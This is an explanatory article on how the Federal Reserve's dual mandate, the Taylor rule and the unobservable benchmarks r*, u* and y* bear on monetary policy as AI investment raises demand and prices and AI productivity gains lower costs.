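# Artificial intelligence and the central bank's mandate: how monetary policy responds to AI's effects on demand, supply and employment

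## The mandate, the policy rate and the benchmarks behind a rate decision

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. The central bank of the United States is the Federal Reserve. Congress has given it two main goals for monetary policy, stable prices and maximum employment, and artificial intelligence affects both.

Technology companies are spending heavily on data centres, chips, power supply and software (the "AI buildout"), and this competes with other spending for materials and workers. The buildout is already raising some consumer prices. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September, the staff attributed the past year's rise in inflation mostly to tariffs, energy and input costs, and higher prices for technology goods, and they linked the higher technology prices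 to the buildout. AI may also let firms produce more at lower cost, which would hold prices down. It may also take over paid work and leave some people unemployed.

AI's effects on demand, supply and employment can all occur at once, but the central bank has essentially one instrument for responding to them. When it raises its interest rate, it restrains the company building a data centre, but also the family buying a car and the small firm that might have hired a laid-off clerk. It cannot set a separate rate for each. The Federal Reserve has other tools. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, with its rate near zero, it bought roughly $3.7 trillion of longer-term securities and gave guidance about future rates. But those tools also work through interest rates and asset prices, and so through total spending.

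### What Congress asked for

The Federal Reserve's goals come from a single sentence that Congress added to the Federal Reserve Act in November 1977. That sentence, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, requires the central bank to keep the growth of money and credit in line with "the economy's long run potential to increase production", so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". These three goals are usually called a dual mandate because, according to the Federal Reserve's online explainer *Monetary Policy*, long-term rates tend to settle at moderate levels once prices are stable and people who want work can find it. The phrase about production matters for AI because it already ties the growth of money to what the economy is able to make.

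The Act sets no numerical targets, but the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the body inside the Federal Reserve that votes on interest rates, has set one for inflation. It has published its interpretation of the mandate since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026), and it defines stable prices as inflation of 2 percent a year. It measures inflation with the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which covers what US consumers buy. The FOMC aims for inflation a little above zero partly because interest rates are then a little higher in normal times, which leaves more room to cut them in a slump.

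The FOMC deliberately sets no such figure for employment. Monetary policy is the main influence on inflation over the long run, so the FOMC can set a numerical inflation target and be held accountable for it. The highest level of employment that an economy can sustain depends largely on factors other than monetary policy, such as people's skills and how easily employers find them. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) describes this level as changing over time and not directly measurable, and concludes that a fixed goal would be inappropriate. Suppose the FOMC had promised 4 percent unemployment and the sustainable rate then rose to 5 percent, which AI could cause. The FOMC would hold interest rates down to create jobs that extra spending cannot sustain, and the result would be inflation.

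Usually the two goals call for the same decision. When they do not, the statement commits the FOMC to a "balanced approach", which weighs how far each goal is from being met and how long each is likely to take to come right. (Other central banks work under differently worded mandates, many of which put price stability first.)

### From the policy rate to hiring and prices

The FOMC steers the federal funds rate, which banks pay one another for overnight loans of the balances they keep at the Federal Reserve. It does this mainly through the interest the Federal Reserve pays on those balances, because a bank has little reason to lend for less than it earns by leaving its money there. On 16 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced an increase of a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening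 Statement*, 2026). That was still the range in late November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026), with the next meeting due on 8 and 9 December.

Short-term rates, such as those on Treasury bills, credit lines and floating-rate mortgages, follow the federal funds rate closely. Longer-term rates matter more for jobs, because people and firms pay for houses, machinery and buildings over many years. These rates depend on where lenders expect the policy rate to go, so they can move before the FOMC acts.

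Rate changes then affect asset prices. When rates rise, bonds become more attractive relative to shares, and share prices tend to fall. More expensive mortgages put downward pressure on house prices. Higher US rates also attract foreign money, which tends to strengthen the dollar and makes US products more expensive abroad. With less wealth and costlier credit, households put off large purchases, and firms drop projects that would have been barely profitable at the old rate. Employers with fewer orders hire fewer people. Prices and wages then rise more slowly. A rate cut has the opposite effects.

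The FOMC notes in its statement that monetary policy affects the economy with a lag. It doesn't give the length, but economists usually allow a year or more for the full effect on inflation. Much of the effect of a December 2026 decision will therefore come in late 2027, so the FOMC has to judge how AI will be affecting prices and jobs by then, as well as how it is affecting them now.

Each step from the policy rate to employment depends on spending. Lower rates can therefore restore jobs lost because customers stopped buying, but they may not restore jobs lost because software does the work more cheaply, even if customers buy more.

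### Three benchmarks that nobody can observe

To decide whether spending is too strong or too weak, the FOMC has to compare the economy's current state with a sustainable one, which no statistical agency measures. Economists describe that sustainable state with three benchmarks, which they mark with an asterisk and sometimes call "the stars".

Potential output, y*, is the most the economy can produce without inflation rising. The output gap is actual output minus potential output, and a positive gap means the economy is overheating.

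The natural rate of unemployment, u*, is the rate that remains when demand is neither too strong nor too weak. It is well above zero, since some people are always between jobs and others lack the skills that vacancies require. The usual stand-in is the unemployment rate that FOMC members expect in the "longer run". The St. Louis Fed's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Civilian Unemployment Rate* (2026) defines this as the rate the economy should converge to under appropriate policy if no further shocks hit it. The middle estimate was 4.2 percent in March 2026.

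The neutral rate, r*, is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. It can be nominal (the rate a borrower sees in the contract) or real (that rate minus inflation). If the real neutral rate is 1 percent and inflation is 2 percent, the nominal neutral rate is 3 percent.

Central banks can't directly observe the benchmarks behind a rate decision. Statisticians measure output and unemployment, but they can't measure potential output, which is how much the economy could produce before prices began to climb, or the natural rate of unemployment, which is the rate that would remain if demand were exactly right. Market interest rates are visible, but they don't reveal the long-run neutral rate because shocks are always disturbing the economy. In a 2026 speech on AI, Anna Paulson, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared the neutral rate to a mythical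 beast because it belongs to a moment of full employment, 2 percent inflation, growth at potential and no shocks, which she called an "unlikely alignment".

So economists infer the benchmarks from data they can observe. If inflation rises while unemployment is 4 percent, a model may estimate that u* is above 4 percent. But tariffs or an oil shock can also raise inflation, so the model has to estimate how much each cause contributed. The resulting estimates have sometimes been too high or too low for years. AI makes the benchmarks harder to infer because it could change all three. Faster productivity growth would raise y* and probably r*, and a mismatch between workers and jobs would raise u*.

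The jobs figures for November 2026 show why u* is hard to estimate. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent, according to the Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). The rate fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, as Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the report "awesomely strong" because he thought employers had nearly run out of people to hire. But shrinking payrolls, and wages growing more slowly than prices, could also be signs of weak demand for labour. The published numbers are not enough to determine which reading of u* is right.

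### Why the source of a shock matters

A demand shock moves output and prices in the same direction. The AI buildout is a demand shock while construction is under way, because it raises demand for chips, transformers and electricians, and firms respond by producing more and charging more. The FOMC's choice is then fairly easy in principle, since a higher policy rate pulls both spending and inflation back towards where they should be. Economists call this "leaning against" the shock.

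A supply shock moves output and prices in opposite directions. If AI lets an insurer handle twice as many claims with the same staff, and enough other firms do something similar, the economy can produce more and costs come down. Output rises, but so has y*, and there is no overheating to correct. A rate increase would only keep production below what the economy can now manage. Spending in fact has to grow if anyone is to buy the extra output; where it does not, firms are left with idle capacity, inflation sinks below target, and the case for a lower rate becomes strong. This is what it means for policy to "accommodate" a gain in supply. (A permanent rise in productivity growth may also raise r*, which pulls the other way.)

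Supply can also shrink. An oil shock raises prices and lowers output, so a rate that is right for inflation is wrong for employment, and the central bank has to use its "balanced approach" to weigh one goal against the other.

AI complicates this distinction because a data centre adds only to demand while it is being built, then adds to supply once its computers do useful work for paying customers. The economics site Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a 2026 commentary on AI and the Federal Reserve, judges that the effect on demand has dominated so far, because much of the new capacity is not yet producing anything. It also warns that a committee that mistakes a gain in supply for a surge in demand will raise rates when it ought to lower them. Paulson worried about the reverse mistake, that policy might stay on hold through a burst of growth that looks like productivity but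 is actually overheating, and she doubted that anyone could tell the two apart in real time.

### A simple rule for the policy rate

Economists often combine these ingredients in a formula. The best known is the rule that John Taylor published in 1993. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* (2026), a part of its July report to Congress, sets out a version that amounts to this:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + (u* − u)

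Here i is the nominal federal funds rate that the rule prescribes, and π is inflation over the past year. The Federal Reserve uses "core" PCE inflation, which leaves out food and energy, because it predicts future overall inflation better than current overall inflation does. The 2 is the inflation target, r* is the real neutral rate, u is the current unemployment rate and u* is the natural one. All the variables are in percent.

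The first two terms add up to the nominal rate that would be neutral at today's inflation. The third adds half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds the target. An extra point of inflation thus raises the prescribed rate by one and a half points. The additional half point is needed to discourage spending, because if the policy rate only kept pace with inflation, borrowing would cost the same in real terms. The last term adds a point for each point by which unemployment is below its natural rate. With inflation at 2 percent and unemployment at u*, the last two terms are zero and the rule prescribes r* + 2.

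Other versions, including the one in the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*, replace the unemployment gap with the output gap and give it a weight of 0.5. The substitution relies on Okun's law, the observed tendency of output and unemployment to move in opposite directions. The two weights are equivalent if one percentage point of unemployment corresponds to about two percent of output.

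The baseline uses core inflation of 3.2 percent, the August figure that Warsh cited. FOMC members' June projections, tabulated in Yardeni Research's *Interactive Tool*, put the longer-run federal funds rate at 3.1 percent in nominal terms. Subtracting 2 percent inflation gives an r* of 1.1 percent. The same projections put u* at 4.2 percent, and unemployment is 4.0 percent.

i = 1.1 + 3.2 + 0.5(3.2 − 2) + (4.2 − 4.0) = 1.1 + 3.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 5.1

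Two of these inputs have since changed. Core inflation reached 3.3 percent in October, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). The September projections raised the longer-run federal funds rate to 3.2 percent, according to *美联储点阵图*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

| | Baseline | Newer inputs |
|---|---|---|
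| Core PCE inflation, π | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Real neutral rate, r* | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Natural unemployment rate, u* | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Unemployment rate, u | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Prescribed policy rate, i | 5.1 | 5.35 |

Either result is more than a percentage point above the actual range of 3.75 to 4 percent, but the calculation is sensitive to how inflation is measured. With total PCE inflation, which was 3.8 percent in October, the newer figure rises to 6.1 percent. A change in the BEA's methods this autumn lowered the staff's estimate of August core inflation from 3.4 to 3.2 percent, which took 0.3 points off the prescribed rate without any change in the economy.

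The rule also shows how AI could affect a rate decision. Suppose layoffs push unemployment from 4 to 5 percent. If u* stays at 4.2, the prescription drops by a full point, from 5.35 to 4.35. If the displaced workers cannot fill the jobs on offer and u* also rises by a point, the prescription does not change, even though the published unemployment rate is the same in both cases. If productivity gains lowered inflation by half a point, the prescription would fall by 0.75 points, but a half-point rise in r* would offset 0.5 points of that drop.

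The FOMC regularly consults several such formulas as benchmarks, but none of them binds it. The July report gives some of the reasons: a simple rule responds to only a few variables, and two of the inputs are estimates of things that nobody can observe. The rule's prescriptions also use actual inflation and unemployment, which would have evolved differently if the policy rate had followed the rule all along. One could add that the formula has only one term for inflation, so it treats a tenth of a point from tariffs the same as a tenth of a point from the rush to buy memory chips, even though the tariff effect may fade by itself and the chip effect may last as long as the AI buildout.

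## AI investment as a source of demand and inflation

Companies building AI computing capacity add to demand across the economy by buying processors and memory chips, hiring builders and contracting for electricity. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the five largest investors (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) made about $200 billion in capital investments in 2024, and that projections put the figure close to $1 trillion by 2027. By comparison, all private investment in the United States totals about $5.5 trillion a year. Suppliers could hardly keep up with such a large, rapid increase.

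### From chip orders to household prices

The process is clearest in memory chips. Data centres and laptops draw on the same chip factories, and a new factory takes years to build, so when data centres order more, the price rises for every buyer. Economists at JPMorgan Chase expected some memory chips to cost as much as 400 percent more by the end of 2026 than in 2024, according to *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026). In July, Goldman Sachs estimated that the prices of some types had risen more than tenfold since early 2025, according to the Chinese-language *AI加剧美国通胀？* (杨). In June, Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15 to 25 percent, citing the cost of memory and storage, and a top-range MacBook rose from $1,699 to $1,999. Nintendo gave the same reason when it announced a higher price for its Switch 2 console.

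AI investment affects inflation less directly through electricity. Data centres use about 6 percent of US electricity and absorb a growing share of new generating capacity. Their demand pushes up electricity prices, which raises household bills and the costs of firms outside AI. Steel makers complain about these higher costs, although data-centre construction also pushes up the price of the steel they sell.

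Builders also compete for workers. One Maryland contractor raised pay by 35 percent to keep its staff, according to CRE Daily's *Fed Beige Book Finds Modest Growth Led by Data Centers*. In the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), several FOMC participants reported notable wage increases for electricians, machinists and engineers. This pressure looks local so far, since average hourly earnings across the economy rose 3.1 percent in the year to August, a smaller increase than a year earlier.

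The AI boom also raises demand through the stock market. The S&P 500 rose 80 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and late July 2026, led by AI-linked companies. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed whom Horwich interviewed, estimates that people spend about 3 cents more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. By his estimate, the gains add between 0.5 and 1 percent of GDP to consumption each year. Some of the rise would presumably have happened without AI, so this figure probably overstates AI's effect. The richest tenth of households own almost 90 percent of US stocks and mutual funds. They spend the gains mostly on things other than computers, so this part of the AI boom can raise the price of a restaurant meal or a flight.

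### How much AI investment adds to growth

According to Money and Banking, AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to annual US growth by early 2026, just short of the peak that technology investment reached in 1999. The estimate uses investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development as a rough proxy for AI investment, so it includes drug research and ordinary office software but excludes data-centre buildings.

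It also leaves imports in, which matters more. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre in Ohio, including $6 billion on servers made in Taiwan. US investment rises by $10 billion and imports rise by $6 billion, so GDP rises by only $4 billion, because the work of making the servers was done in Taiwan.

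The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026) report that staff linked the AI buildout to strong imports of high-tech equipment, and the July minutes record that net exports were subtracting from growth. AI investment's net contribution to growth is therefore below one percentage point, perhaps well below.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated in November that AI investment accounted for about 65 percent of US growth over the previous three quarters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*. Slok's number is a share of growth, while the Money and Banking figure is in percentage points. If the economy is growing by 2 percent a year, 65 percent of that is 1.3 points, so Slok's estimate is only a little higher. Slok has the same reservation about imports,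 and says the true share is "likely somewhat smaller" without equipment bought abroad.

Even the net figure may overstate how much total demand has grown. McKay notes that private investment as a share of GDP has been roughly flat since 2018, because housing investment has shrunk while AI investment has grown. If data centres use electricians and savings that would otherwise have gone into houses, the mix of spending changes but the total grows little.

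However, investment might have fallen without AI. In an August staff paper quoted in Heidelberger's *Relatively Untariffed AI Inputs Saved US Economy from Tariff Drag* (2026), four Federal Reserve economists used a model to estimate the effects of the recent tariff increases alone. They found a GDP loss of about 0.7 percent and 0.7 points of additional inflation. In their model, the investment boom was strong enough to keep the economy growing despite the tariffs, and it raised prices modestly. If AI investment replaced demand lost to tariffs and high interest rates, the boom accounts for a good deal of recent growth, even though the economy as a whole does not look like one in an investment boom.

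### How much AI adds to inflation

Total PCE inflation was 3.8 percent in August 2026 and core inflation 3.4 percent, or 3.6 and 3.2 percent under the BEA's revised method. The Federal Reserve's staff attributed the rise over the year mostly to tariffs, energy and input costs, and technology goods, but the September minutes give no figure for each.

The BEA's revision is itself related to AI. The price index for consumer software used to include blank storage media such as flash drives, so a shortage of memory chips showed up as software inflation. The Richmond Fed's *AI imprint on prices and inflation* reports that prices for "computer software and accessories" rose 14.5 percent in the year to May, the most since the series began in 1977. Federal Reserve economists estimated that storage media might account for about a quarter of the category's rise between November 2025 and March 2026.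 The BEA decided to remove storage media from the index, starting with the August data and going back five years.

Two groups of economists have tried to separate AI's share of inflation. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) looked at video and information-processing equipment, a category that has largely escaped tariffs. Its prices fell by 6.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2019 but rose by 12.2 percent in the year to July 2026, a swing of 18.7 points. The category makes up 2.4 percent of core consumer spending, so AI added about 0.4 points to core inflation (2.4 percent of 18.7). They estimate that tariffs added 0.2 to 0.4 points.

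This method assumes that prices would have kept falling at the old pace, and it attributes the entire difference to AI. It also covers only one category. Goldman Sachs added up several categories and in October reached a similar total of about 0.45 points, according to *AI投资热潮正给通胀加压* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 金十数据.

| Channel in Goldman's October estimate | Effect on core PCE inflation, in percentage points |
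|---|---|
| Software and accessories | about 0.20 |
| Computers and other consumer electronics | about 0.15 over the coming year |
| Electricity | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Industrial metals | about 0.05 |

(Core inflation leaves out household energy bills, so electricity gets in only through what firms charge for other things.)

Goldman considers most of the software item a measurement bias. Without that bias, the effect would be nearer 0.3 points than 0.45, so the close agreement between the two totals looks partly accidental. Still, in both estimates AI's effect is in the same range as that of tariffs and is not the main reason inflation is above target. Without AI's 0.45 points, October's core inflation would still have been almost 2.9 percent.

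A contribution of this size still matters for the policy rate. Under the simple rule described earlier, an extra 0.45 percentage points of inflation raises the prescribed rate by nearly 0.7 points, or between two and three ordinary rate increases.

Whether the FOMC should respond to AI's contribution to inflation depends on how long it lasts. Inflation measures the change in prices, so if a memory chip goes from $10 to $50 and stays there, it stops adding to inflation after a year. Central banks often "look through" a one-off increase of this kind, leaving interest rates alone while they wait for it to drop out of the yearly figure. Goldman forecasts a similar pattern, with AI's contribution reaching about 0.5 points at the end of 2026 and falling to 0.1 by the end of 2027. Because monetary policy acts with a lag, much of the effect of a rate increase in December 2026 would come after this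 pressure had mostly gone.

Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, said in *SF Fed president* (Brown and Irwin, 2026) that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply catches up, and so last longer than a shock the Federal Reserve would normally look through. John Williams of the New York Fed has argued that a persistent imbalance should not be ignored. In July, several FOMC participants thought the price effects were still confined to a few categories, while several others thought AI investment was already raising prices more widely by adding to total demand, or soon would. By late October, several participants saw price pressure spreading beyond the industries that supply data centres.

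That disagreement is about whether only certain goods have become more expensive or demand has risen more broadly. If the increase is limited to chips and laptops, buyers will economise on them and prices will stop rising when new factories open. If rising share prices and construction wages are raising spending across the economy, new chip factories won't help much, and the central bank has an ordinary demand shock to counter. Price data for single categories can't settle this, since more expensive laptops are consistent with both explanations. Moderate wage growth is some evidence that the increase is limited to certain goods.

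### Who gives way when interest rates rise

Tighter monetary policy can offset a demand shock only if somebody spends less. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argues that AI companies won't. In a commentary that Lichtenberg quotes, he calls AI-related demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach" and concludes that the Federal Reserve could offset it only by creating "near-recessionary conditions" among borrowers who do respond to higher interest rates. These are mainly small firms and households with mortgages or car loans.

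There is good reason to expect higher interest rates to reduce AI investment less than housing investment. Leaving taxes aside, the yearly cost of using a piece of capital is roughly its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which it loses value. If a company borrows at 6 percent to buy $100 of servers that lose 20 percent of their value a year, the yearly cost is $26. A one-point rise in the interest rate increases it to $27, or by about 4 percent. For $100 of housing, with a 7 percent mortgage and 2 percent for wear, the same rise increases the yearly cost from $9 to $10, or by 11 percent, almost three times as much in percentage terms. A company that expects AI to transform its business, or fears that a rival will get there first, is also unlikely to cancel a data centre because its yearly cost rises by 4 percent.

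Events in 2026 look much as Donovan would predict. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed minutes* that mortgage rates went above 7 percent and home sales dwindled. The Federal Reserve's *Beige Book* (2026) for September, a survey of business contacts around the country, found that residential construction had declined and that rising financing costs were helping to hold back car sales, while some districts reported extensive data-centre construction. In July, credit was easy for larger businesses and somewhat tight for many small businesses and households.

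These households are hardly the source of the inflation. Their pay is rising more slowly than prices, and Donovan thinks they have kept spending by saving less and taking side jobs, as Pringle reported in *Unless you’re helping build a data center or have a side hustle* (2026). In Donovan's view, labour costs are not driving inflation. If AI-related goods keep adding 0.45 points to core inflation and the FOMC still wants to bring the total down toward its 2 percent target, all other prices have to rise slowly enough to offset that contribution, and that slowdown has to come from borrowers who respond to interest rates.

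But housing by itself is a poor test of monetary policy, because AI investment also hurts housing directly. It raises the cost of building materials and may draw funds away from housing. In September the manager of the Federal Reserve's market operations said that market commentators' explanations for higher Treasury yields included heavy borrowing for AI. Mortgage rates tend to move with those yields, so AI can make a family's mortgage more expensive before the FOMC acts.

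Donovan's claim also leaves out part of AI-related demand. Monetary policy can affect the spending that comes from share gains, since higher rates tend to lower share prices. If McKay is right that this spending amounts to as much as 1 percent of GDP, it is comparable to the net contribution of the investment itself.

A company that has to sell bonds every few months to build data centres must pay attention to its lenders, unlike one that builds them out of its profits. In July, a few FOMC participants pointed out that borrowing, including credit from regional banks and non-bank lenders, was funding more of the sector's investment. The extra interest that hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) pay on their bonds compared with safer borrowers, known as the spread, had widened further in the weeks before the July meeting. It was still wide in September, when the Federal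 Reserve's market manager attributed this to the volume of bonds and how long investors had to hold them.

AI investment kept growing strongly through those months, so the largest companies seem willing to pay more to borrow. But bond spreads widened partly because these companies were investing so much, so it is hard to tell how investment responds when borrowing costs rise for other reasons. A quarter-point increase in September is also too recent to have shown its effects. Those effects are more likely to appear among smaller data-centre developers, since they have less cash of their own and private lenders have become more cautious.

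In October, many FOMC participants who preferred to leave the policy rate unchanged wanted to learn more about whether AI investment demand would last, how financing conditions would change and what effect the September increase was having, according to 华尔街见闻. Donovan is probably right about who would cut back first. But his description of AI investment as "beyond the Fed's reach" becomes less accurate as companies fund more of it with bonds instead of profits. An investment boom that depends on lenders may barely respond to higher rates for a long time and then fall sharply and suddenly.

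### If the investment stops

AI investment stops adding to growth when it stops rising, even if it stays high. If investment rises from $500 billion to $800 billion in a year, the additional $300 billion adds about one percentage point to US growth before imports are subtracted. If it stays at $800 billion the next year, it adds nothing, although the amount of building is unchanged. A return to $500 billion would subtract about one point, again before accounting for imports. Imports would reduce the loss, as they reduced the gain, because many of the cancelled orders would have gone to factories in Asia.

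AI investment could halt because revenue disappoints, lenders pull back, or local communities object, as voters in 44 places did in November. Construction workers and equipment suppliers would lose work first. Share prices would probably fall at the same time or earlier, and household spending would follow. Using McKay's figure of 3 cents less spending per dollar of lost wealth, a $10 trillion fall in stock wealth would reduce consumption by $300 billion a year, or roughly 1 percent of GDP. By Okun's law, that would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point, before counting the lost investment or any help from lower interest rates. The job losses from lower spending would begin among people who provide goods and services to wealthy households.

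Debt could make this worse. According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the FOMC's October discussion, almost all participants spoke about the risks if returns on AI investment disappoint, and most noted that AI debt was growing quickly, much of it through complex and opaque arrangements. The staff singled out off-balance-sheet leases and circular financing. In an off-balance-sheet lease, a technology company commits to years of payments for a data centre that another firm owns, so the obligation does not appear among its debts. In circular financing, AI companies fund one another. For example, a chip maker might invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the maker's chips. Both companies then report healthy business, but if the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer. Lenders with losses of this kind tend to become stricter with all borrowers, including firms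 unconnected to AI.

The Bank of England gave a similar warning in late November, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In its *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area had become more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. Share prices had fallen, but the Bank still considered them "stretched" on some measures.

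Technology stocks had fallen a good deal. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The debt that finances data centres also performed poorly in November.

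None of this amounts to a bust yet, and the November jobs figures described earlier can be read either way. But share prices usually turn before the economy does. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, and the US economy went into recession a year later. The Federal Reserve cut its policy rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent during 2001, but unemployment still rose from 3.9 percent in December 2000 to 5.7 percent a year later, and peaked at 6.3 percent in June 2003. Companies that had bought too much equipment in the boom did not want more, even at lower interest rates, although house building held up well.

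The difference Donovan describes would also work in the other direction. Rate cuts after an AI bust would do little to restart data centre construction, but they would help the housing market, which high rates have been holding down, and electricians who wire data centres can also wire houses. The job losses would be largely cyclical, so monetary policy could help reduce them. A fall in demand also lowers inflation, so both parts of the mandate would eventually justify cutting rates.

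The Federal Reserve would find it difficult to decide how to respond to a market fall before the jobs figures are clearly bad. *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) lists four occasions since 2000 (in 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019) when market turbulence led the Federal Reserve towards easier policy. In 2016 and 2019, inflation had persistently been below 2 percent, so there was little to lose by reacting early. Inflation has now been above 2 percent for nearly six years. If the FOMC cuts rates at the first sign of trouble and the boom continues, it will have made inflation worse. If it waits until the jobs figures are clearly bad, unemployment will keep rising for some time after it acts, because monetary policy works with a lag. Tim Duy of the research firm SGH Macro Advisors expects it to wait. With inflation still above target, he wrote, the fall in markets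 would have to become "considerably more severe" to prevent further rate increases in January and March.

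## Faster productivity as a source of supply

When AI lets firms produce more with the same staff, it puts downward pressure on prices mostly by reducing the labour cost of each unit, because pay is the largest production cost in the economy as a whole.

### From output per hour to prices

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and the unit labour cost is hourly pay divided by output per hour. An insurance clerk who earns $30 an hour and settles three claims in that time costs the insurer $10 a claim. If software helps her settle four, the cost falls to $7.50. For the whole economy, economists usually work with growth rates:

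growth in unit labour costs ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in productivity

US hourly earnings rose 3.1 percent in the year to August 2026. When Paulson spoke in March, productivity growth had averaged 2.6 percent a year for a couple of years, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the latest yearly figure available (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

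| Productivity growth, percent | Growth in unit labour costs if pay rises 3.1 percent |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (average of the 2010s) | 1.6 |
| 2.1 (year to the third quarter of 2026) | 1.0 |
| 2.6 (average of the years before March 2026) | 0.5 |

US productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and unit labour costs fell by 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In manufacturing, productivity rose by only 0.3 percent, and unit labour costs rose by 2.7 percent. Pay growth, the sum of productivity growth and unit labour cost growth, was about 3 percent both in manufacturing and in business as a whole. Productivity therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference in unit labour cost growth.

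Lower labour costs don't automatically lead to lower prices. A firm with few competitors can keep its price and take the saving as profit, and prices also have to cover materials, energy and tariffs. Productivity growth is already holding down labour costs, the largest cost, with unit labour costs growing by only about 1 percent a year. Core inflation was still above target in October, at 3.3 percent.

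### Why the relief fades

Suppose productivity growth rises permanently from 1.5 to 2.5 percent. At first pay keeps rising at its old pace, because many firms review it only once a year and nobody is sure yet that productivity growth has changed. Growth in unit labour costs therefore drops by a percentage point, which puts downward pressure on inflation. But each hour of work now brings in more revenue, so firms compete harder for staff and workers ask for more pay. Once pay growth has also risen by a percentage point, unit labour costs grow as fast as they did before, and the downward pressure on inflation ends, while real wages continue to grow faster than they did before productivity growth rose.

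Some of this catching up may still be ahead. If inflation is 2 percent and workers' share of income is stable, hourly pay can rise by 2 percent plus productivity growth, or 4.1 percent at the latest yearly rate. Pay is growing a percentage point more slowly than that, and more slowly than prices. If workers try to recover what they have lost, unit labour costs will rise faster even if productivity keeps growing well.

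Pay might also fail to catch up with productivity. In his speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) mentions that AI could displace workers and reduce their share of income. Labour costs would then stay low for longer, though shareholders might receive much of the saving.

Over longer periods, inflation depends on how fast total spending grows compared with output, and the central bank influences spending. If spending grows by 5 percent a year and output by 2 percent, prices rise by about 3 percent. If AI raises output growth to 3 percent and spending growth doesn't change, inflation falls to 2 percent. But if low interest rates let spending growth rise to 6 percent, inflation returns to 3 percent despite the productivity gain.

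### Whether people expect the gains

In April 2024, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, by Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, which models AI as a permanent increase in productivity that is larger in some industries than in others. The model is calibrated with an index of each industry's exposure to AI. The paper is theoretical: it assumes the productivity gain and works out what would follow. In the model, output, consumption and investment all rise, in both the short and the long run. An industry's initial exposure to AI has little correlation with how much its output eventually grows, presumably because cheaper inputs and higher incomes spread the benefits to other industries.

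The effect of AI on inflation depends on whether people anticipate the productivity gains. Aldasoro and colleagues found that when people don't anticipate them, AI lowers inflation at first. Firms can produce more, but households keep spending as if their incomes would follow the old path, so demand grows less than supply. When people fully anticipate the gains, inflation rises immediately, because households spend some of the income they expect and firms order equipment for a larger market before the extra capacity to meet this demand exists.

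Job losses can also hold back demand. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, noted that demand depends partly on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. A laid-off claims clerk, for example, cuts her spending even though her old employer now handles more claims.

Later work pays more attention to how long the gains last and how quickly people notice them. Musalem uses a standard model in which prices adjust slowly. If productivity jumps and then drifts back, people don't expect to be much richer, so the fall in costs outweighs any rise in demand and inflation declines. If productivity keeps growing faster for years, expected incomes rise much more, so households want to borrow and firms want to invest. The extra demand for labour can raise wages by more than productivity lowers costs, and inflation then rises unless the central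 bank raises its interest rate. The argument that AI will lower inflation soon is therefore weaker the longer its benefits last.

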